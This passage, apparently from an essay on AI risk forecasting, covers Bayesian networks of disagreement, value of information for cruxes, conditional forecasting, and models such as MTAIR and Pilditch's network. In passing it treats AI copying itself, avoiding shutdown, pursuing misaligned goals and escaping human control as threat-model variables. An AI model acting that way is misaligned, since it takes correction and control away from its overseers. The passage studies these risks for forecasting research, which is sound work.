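| Ana | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Ben | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
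| Carla | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Dev | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

In an ordinary survey, Ana and Carla would give the same answers as each other, and so would Ben and Dev. But Ana and Ben disagree only about S. When both suppose that S is true, they give identical estimates, and the correlation between T and H disappears. Carla and Dev have the same credence in S. When they suppose that S is true, Carla's estimates of both T and H are still much higher than Dev's, so something other than S must explain the difference.

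Real disagreements may be more like Carla and Dev's, since one of the best short-term cruxes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* would narrow a 20-point gap by only about 1 point.

The remaining correlation in Carla's and Dev's answers could have several causes. They might disagree about another fact, such as how easy human-level AI is to build. The survey can test this by asking both to suppose that fact as well and seeing whether their estimates move closer. If they learned about AI from different communities, the correlation should be much weaker among people who share the same teachers and reading. If the cause is a general mood, it should also affect answers that no shared fact could connect, including answers about other subjects. Heninger suggested checking whether people who are gloomy about AI are also gloomy about other fields.

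The survey also needs questions about dependence within each person's beliefs. Respondents could estimate how hard alignment would be if S is true and AI comes early, and again if S is true and AI comes late. If S is the only link between T and H for a respondent, her two answers should be the same. If they differ, either she has a bypass path in mind or S is too broad for her and needs to be split, just as it had to be split into fast and slow versions for the loss data.

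It is better to ask about S than about dates, because people who suppose the same date may be imagining very different worlds. In the forecasting thread started by elifland, one participant said that a person who accepted Ajeya Cotra's slower forecast should put the risk of catastrophe below 50%, but gave a higher figure when supposing that AGI arrives in about 20 years. The late date had made the participant think of futures in which AI is easy to build but something delays it, such as a frightening accident that leads to a 15-year ban, until North Korea builds it anyway.

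Each person's answers must also be consistent with one another. Her overall estimate should equal the average of her two conditional estimates, weighted by her credence in S and in not-S. Elifland's answers in the thread pass a similar check. Weighted by the probability of each arrival period, they average 50.45%, and the overall estimate was about 50%. If a respondent's answers fail this check by a wide margin, her overall figure may not come from her model.

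People who are nearly certain of S may struggle to imagine that it is false, so their answers to that half of the survey will be less reliable. Mood can also influence credence in S itself, which is a harder problem. Ana might believe that deep learning will reach human-level AI because she finds the idea frightening, while Ben dismisses it because he is cheerful. Their conditional answers would still match, and the researchers would attribute their whole disagreement to S. To detect this, the researchers would have to check whether people's credence in S correlates with their answers about unrelated dangers, or ask how probable they think the evidence for S would be if S were false.

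## Attempts to write the network down

Some researchers have asked people to spell out how their beliefs about AI depend on one another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 worked together to find out why. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eleven participants, all specialists in relevant fields, were worried, and the other eleven, nine superforecasters and two specialists, were sceptical. The institute published the results in 2024.

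Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates had hardly converged. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

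The median chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% among worried participants. Doubts about whether human-level AI will arrive this century therefore can't explain the gap. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. In the basic network, these are mostly disagreements about H and the arrows into C, not about S.

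### What one question is worth

The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates a lot and will mostly be known by 2030. The institute ranked the cruxes by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. This depends on how far each possible answer would move her estimate and how likely she thinks that answer is.

In the institute's illustration, a worried participant has an estimate of 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance, and her estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

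The institute compares such a question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. At 25% it is 0.811, which the oracle would reduce to zero. The question leaves her with 0.335 if the event happens and 0.878 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.769. So she expects the question to remove 0.042, about 5% of what the oracle would. In each group, at least half of the participants had a question worth at least 5% to 10% of an oracle.

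One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation will find by 2030 that AI has dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The expected narrowing is so small because a question can narrow a gap on average only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is. The institute also describes a sceptic with an estimate of 1%, which would rise to 3.37% if some event with a 20% chance happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Suppose she and the worried participant had the same event in mind. Their gap, now 24 points, would shrink to 2.8 if the event happened and widen to 29.3 if it didn't, and the probability-weighted average of these is still 24. The institute makes the related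 point that if one question could be expected to settle much of a large disagreement, people would already disagree less.

Some questions are still much more informative than others. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about events that would change their estimates of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network of such questions. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. The interview-based questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The best question, about AI causing many deaths and governments responding badly, had 6.3% of the value of an oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. The method takes a lot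 of work, and eight raters are too few to say much about forecasters in general.

### Two questions together

The adversarial collaboration did not establish how its questions were related. The institute admits that the questions can't be independent. If METR finds signs of power-seeking, for example, AI is also more likely to be able to write and deploy other AI systems by itself. But nobody asked the participants how strong such correlations are, so the institute does not know how the participants would respond in 2030 to any particular combination of answers.

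Suppose the worried participant has two questions, each with the same numbers as before. The two events might always happen together, or they might be independent given whether the catastrophe will occur. In the second case, each yes multiplies her odds by the same factor, taking them from 0.333 to 0.066 and then to 0.013.

| | Events always coincide | Events independent given the outcome |
|---|---|---|
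| Chance of two yeses | 20% | 4.8% |
| Risk after two yeses | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| Risk after two noes | 29.7% | 34.9% |

Her forecasts on the separate questions are identical in the two columns, so they cannot show which column describes her. For the same reason, nobody can use the published figures to calculate how much of the gap would close if all the questions were answered, or to tell whether a variable like S influences several of the answers. If it does, the first few answers would provide most of the information in the later ones.

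Molly Hickman, who worked on both of the institute's projects, and Rajashree Agrawal developed a way to fill this gap. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025) proposes building a person's model from her conditional forecasts. In its example, someone first gives an outcome a probability of about 10%. She then considers a related event, and her answers imply a probability of 13% for the outcome, as they would if, for instance, she gave the event a 40% chance, and the outcome a 25% chance with the event and 5% without it. She next asks why she gave the event that probability, and repeats the process until she has a network. Another person can then put his own probabilities into her network, or she can put hers into his.

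Hickman points out that two questions can be nearly redundant for one person and separate for another. Arjun thinks in terms of institutional competence, so he expects a government that handles one crisis well to probably handle the next one well too. Bernice treats the two crises as separate. If the questions in the table were about two such crises, Arjun would be close to the left-hand column and Bernice to the right-hand one. Arjun's network includes institutional competence as a common cause, and Bernice's does not. An interviewer could discover this difference by asking each of them how likely the government is to handle the second crisis well if it handled the first one well.

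The proposal doesn't require the 10% and the 13% to match. It treats the mismatch as a sign that the event is informative, since thinking about it changed the person's mind. With the numbers above, about a tenth of the event's score would come from this change of mind rather than from what she expects the event to reveal. A careless forecaster could raise the score by the same amount just by contradicting herself. The person also has to choose between 10% and 13% before anyone can use her network to calculate an update.

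### Four explicit models

Other researchers have tried to map the whole argument about AI risk. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of it in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built on their diagram with software that can accept probabilities. Also in 2022, Toby Pilditch produced a Bayesian network with all its probabilities filled in. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, described a system that uses language models to extract networks from written arguments.

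| Model | Closest variable to S | What it points to | What the structure changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah | "ML scales to AGI?" | The relevance of safety work on present methods | Which research looks worthwhile |
| MTAIR | Deep learning as one of seven routes | The date and the kind of AI | How much the failure of one route delays AI |
| Pilditch | A viable design of any kind | AI's existence, goals, power and escape from control | Risk by 2070, about three times as high as with independent conditions |
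| Meyer | Only what the source text contains | Whatever its author wrote | Depends on the text |

Cottier and Shah's variable is almost the same as S. Their commentary links it to the choice of research, not to arrival dates. Someone who doubts it, or who thinks safety needs deep new insights in any case, has a reason to prefer foundational work to experiments on current systems.

The diagram has no probabilities, and its missing arrows are hard to interpret. In a Bayesian network, a missing arrow means that two variables are independent given certain others. Cottier and Shah left out at least one arrow because the connection was too weak for their "clutter budget", so a missing arrow in their diagram may only mean that the connection is weak. When a reader asked about an arrow they had included, the reply was that, a few months later, the original reason was no longer certain. The diagram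 is a good list of disagreements, but using d-separation on it would be unsafe.

MTAIR comes closest to the fork from S to T and H. It covers seven routes to AI that can do almost all economically relevant mental work, including present deep learning, brain simulation and methods nobody has thought of yet. The first route to succeed sets the date this AI arrives, and so how long researchers have to work on safety. The kind of AI affects which safety problems they must solve.

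The undecided reader had to guess the chance of an early arrival if S is false, and she put it at 20%. In MTAIR, that figure would be calculated from the other six routes. If each had a 5% chance of success by her date and they were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. But MTAIR also includes causes that several routes share, such as whether improving intelligence is easy near the human level. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is easy, in which case each route has an independent 20% chance of success, and that otherwise none can work. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to about 18%.

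MTAIR also estimates dates by comparing AI with earlier technologies and by extrapolating trends, but only the calculation by routes gives the kind of AI as well as the date. When the date comes from one of the other methods, the model has no input on the kind of AI for the safety questions, so it loses the link between T and H that runs through S.

Pilditch's network has eleven yes-or-no variables. A catastrophe requires someone to build an AI that has misaligned goals, can escape human control and has enough power to do the damage. A viable design is a common cause of all four conditions, and Pilditch gives it a 65% chance of existing by 2070. In the network, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100.

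The effect of the common cause, a viable design, can be calculated from Pilditch's central values for 2070. Taken separately, the probabilities are about 44% for misaligned goals, 44% for escape, 13% for sufficient power and 32% for someone building the system. The probability that these conditions lead to catastrophe is about 66%. Multiplying all five as if they were independent gives 0.5%. Multiplying the five probabilities given a viable design, then multiplying the result by the 65% chance of such a design, gives 1.8%. The network's other links reduce this to 1.6%, partly because people who recognise the danger are less willing to build the system.

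The increase is large, but the dependence behind it is partly logical, since an AI that nobody can design cannot have misaligned goals or escape control. A careful chain of conditional probabilities already allows for this. One example is Joe Carlsmith's six-premise estimate, from which Pilditch took several inputs.

The network also can't represent the disagreement between the two readers of the loss data, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of design. If news raised the probability of a viable design from 65% to 75%, the network's risk estimate would rise from 1.6% to 1.8% whether the design was a language model or one of Byrnes's brain-like systems. The second reader, who thinks present methods make alignment easier, would have to split the design variable by method and give each kind of design its own probability of misaligned goals.

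Meyer's system is meant to reduce the labour of building such models. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that formalising one argument by hand, as MTAIR did, took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. The system first lists the claims in a text and the influences between them, then adds probabilities. A variable like S appears only if the writer mentioned it.

Numbers taken from prose also need checking. The chapter's example of its notation gives catastrophe a probability of 5%. It also gives human disempowerment a 20% chance, with a 95% chance of catastrophe if that happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Those numbers imply a 19% chance of catastrophe, not 5%. The example only illustrates a format, but a system that reads real essays will have the same problem, because writers seldom check that their estimates are consistent.

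Meyer proposes handling correlations by assuming independence, testing where that assumption matters, and adding links there. The chapter suggests latent variables for some of these links, such as a research culture that affects both AI progress and spending on safety. The test has to vary the links as well as the numbers. Someone who started with independent conditions in Pilditch's example could vary each of the five probabilities without discovering that four of them share a cause.

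### Getting structure and numbers from experts

Elicitation, the structured questioning of experts, is difficult even before they are asked for probabilities. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, written by members of the MTAIR project, explains that experts may disagree about what the terms mean and whether the concepts make sense. A median date for human-level AI is not very useful if each expert has a different system in mind. People who aren't already worried about a particular technical failure may also not know the term for it well enough to give a useful answer, so a survey about it would mostly reflect the views of people who are worried.

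The project therefore began with a method from anthropology called pile sorting. An interviewer gives an expert a set of cards with terms from AI safety, asks the expert to group them, and discusses the reasons. Experts can add cards or put copies of one card in several groups. This could reveal that someone like Arjun groups two questions together while Bernice separates them. But the team had tried the method only among its own members, and had found no way to summarise the results other than long qualitative discussion.

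Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) described similar problems in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. The paper is mainly about cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, along with some ways of losing control of AI, rather than arrival dates. They note that the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of variables. Five variables form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Most current models treat every pair as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

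A common cause can make this problem manageable. If ten yes-or-no variables depend only on one shared cause, an expert has to supply 21 probabilities: one for the cause, and two for each variable, depending on whether the cause is present or absent. These determine the correlations for all 45 pairs of variables. But Jackson and colleagues warn that adding links can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of the links.

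The workshop considered three sources for the numbers. Specialists know the most, but few understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Good general forecasters are easier to find, but it isn't clear that they can judge how much an AI would help with one technical step of an attack. Language models are cheap and can give coherent answers that correlate with those of human experts, though nobody has shown that these answers are accurate. Using them also means relying on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems, and their answers may be biased towards situations that are common in their training data.

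### Whether detail gives false precision

Many workshop participants doubted that current data justify very detailed models. They thought extra detail could give a false sense of accuracy when the results depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence to draw on, and recommends ways of expressing uncertainty without probabilities.

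Errors can build up when an expert multiplies the probabilities of several steps. If each of six steps has a probability of 80%, given the ones before it, the product is 26%. If she overestimates every step by five points, she gets 38%, and if she underestimates every step by as much, she gets 18%. Errors in different directions would largely cancel. Errors build up most when they have a common cause, such as a gloomy mood that affects every answer, and dividing the question into more steps doesn't remove that cause.

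*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes a method that divides AI-assisted cybercrime into scenarios and estimates how often criminals attempt each one, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm would result. One critic guessed that security experts would give better answers if they were simply given a description of an AI system and asked for the yearly risk. Krys, a co-author of the workshop paper, replied that the detailed questions had worked better in the team's experience, but treated whether the answers can be combined reliably as a separate issue. Good answers to narrow questions are evidence about the parts of a model, but they don't show that the arrows joining those parts are right.

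MTAIR mainly answers the charge of false precision by arguing that decisions already depend on probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. A foundation that pays for research on current language models is betting that the results will still matter when human-level AI arrives. An expert who says "26%" without listing any steps has also made assumptions about how one event leads to another, but nobody else can inspect them. Someone who reads about a loss curve and raises three risk estimates at once has made such assumptions too, and she may be counting the evidence twice even if she won't say whether the three share a cause.

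This reply is a good defence of drawing the network but a weaker one of the final number. Pilditch gives the risk by 2070 as 1.68%, plus or minus 1.25 points. That range reflects uncertainty about the inputs but keeps the arrows fixed. A better test is to build several networks with different arrows and see which conclusions hold in all of them. As Jackson and colleagues point out, two models may give very different estimates of expected damage and still rank the same safety measures in the same order. Similarly, a forecaster who can't defend any of her probabilities to within ten points may find that the loss data raises T more than it raises C in every network she considers plausible, while H rises in some and falls in others.
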